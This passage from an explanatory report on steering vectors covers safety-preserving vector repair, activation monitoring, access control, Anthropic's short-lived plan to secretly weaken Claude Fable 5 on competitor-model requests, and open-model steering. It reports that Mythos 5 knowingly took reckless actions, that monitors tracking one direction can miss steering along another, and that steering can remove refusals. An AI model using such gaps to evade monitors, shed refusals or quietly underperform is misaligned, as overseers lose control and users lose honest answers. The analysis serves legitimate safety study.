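| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept on average 105% of their intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. They also resisted three kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. On harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, the refusal rate on these prompts rose by 50 points.

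This is the best evidence so far that a developer can keep a steering effect without making the model less safe. But the main results cover only three behaviours, chosen because they respond well to steering. The training loss measures refusals, so a vector that passes refusal tests could still make the model dishonest or careless.

### Monitoring and access

Developers can continue monitoring a model after release, for example by using a persona vector to track an unwanted trait in its activations. Anthropic used internal measurements on Mythos 5 to look for states that the model did not put into words, and these indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions crossed a line while it carried them out. But many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a monitor that tracks one direction can miss a change produced along another. A model trained to notice steering could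 warn of unauthorised offsets, though nobody seems to have tested such a model against an adversary who knows about it.

Restricting who may add offsets addresses deliberate misuse. An operator can treat the vector files like program code, recording each change and having a second person approve it, and can extend the checksum to cover them. Access control does not prevent honest mistakes. In the experiments by Xiong's group, only the developer could steer the model, and attacks still became more successful. No one can impose such controls centrally on a model that anyone can download.

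### Use in products

Commercial AI products have made little visible use of offsets up to late 2026. The best-documented plan to use them was Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, and it lasted about two days. The model's system card described safeguards against requests for help with building competing frontier models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the card as listing "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as ways to make the model less effective at such work without telling the user.

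Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many users objected strongly, and within 48 hours the company apologised and changed the policy. Requests that trigger the safeguards now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The revised system card confirms the change. The original wording didn't specify which of the three methods was in use, so even this case doesn't prove that a vector ever altered a customer's answer.

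Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to block more innocent requests to be effective. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, Zvi accepts that reasoning but thinks the secrecy did far more harm than good. If users know that a model may be quietly weakened, any odd answer about machine learning looks like sabotage, even though no safeguard affected the vast majority of those answers. Willison welcomed the visible notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. People were angry about the concealment, and a secret prompt would presumably have angered them too. But offsets are unusually easy to conceal, which may make companies more reluctant to announce them.

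Large developers also have practical reasons to prefer training. Goedecke's 2026 essay *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* argues that the companies that own the best models can retrain them, so they have little need to adjust activations while the models run, and that their customers can't access the activations. People who do have access can often get the same result with a prompt, and Goedecke expects that anything too complex for a prompt, such as knowledge of a large program, would need fine-tuning.

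The mathematics results are a partial exception to his argument, since trained offsets nearly matched full fine-tuning at a fraction of the cost. But a company that has already paid for a full training run gains little from a cheaper substitute that performs slightly worse.

Offsets are better suited to open models, because whoever runs the model controls its activations. DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one's own computer, has steering built in. When the program was released, this feature did little more than make answers longer or shorter, which a prompt can also do. The program's developer, antirez, replied to Goedecke that steering can also change trained behaviour that prompts can't, including refusals. He added that editing the weights can damage a model's abilities more than steering does, and that a user can turn steering on only when needed.
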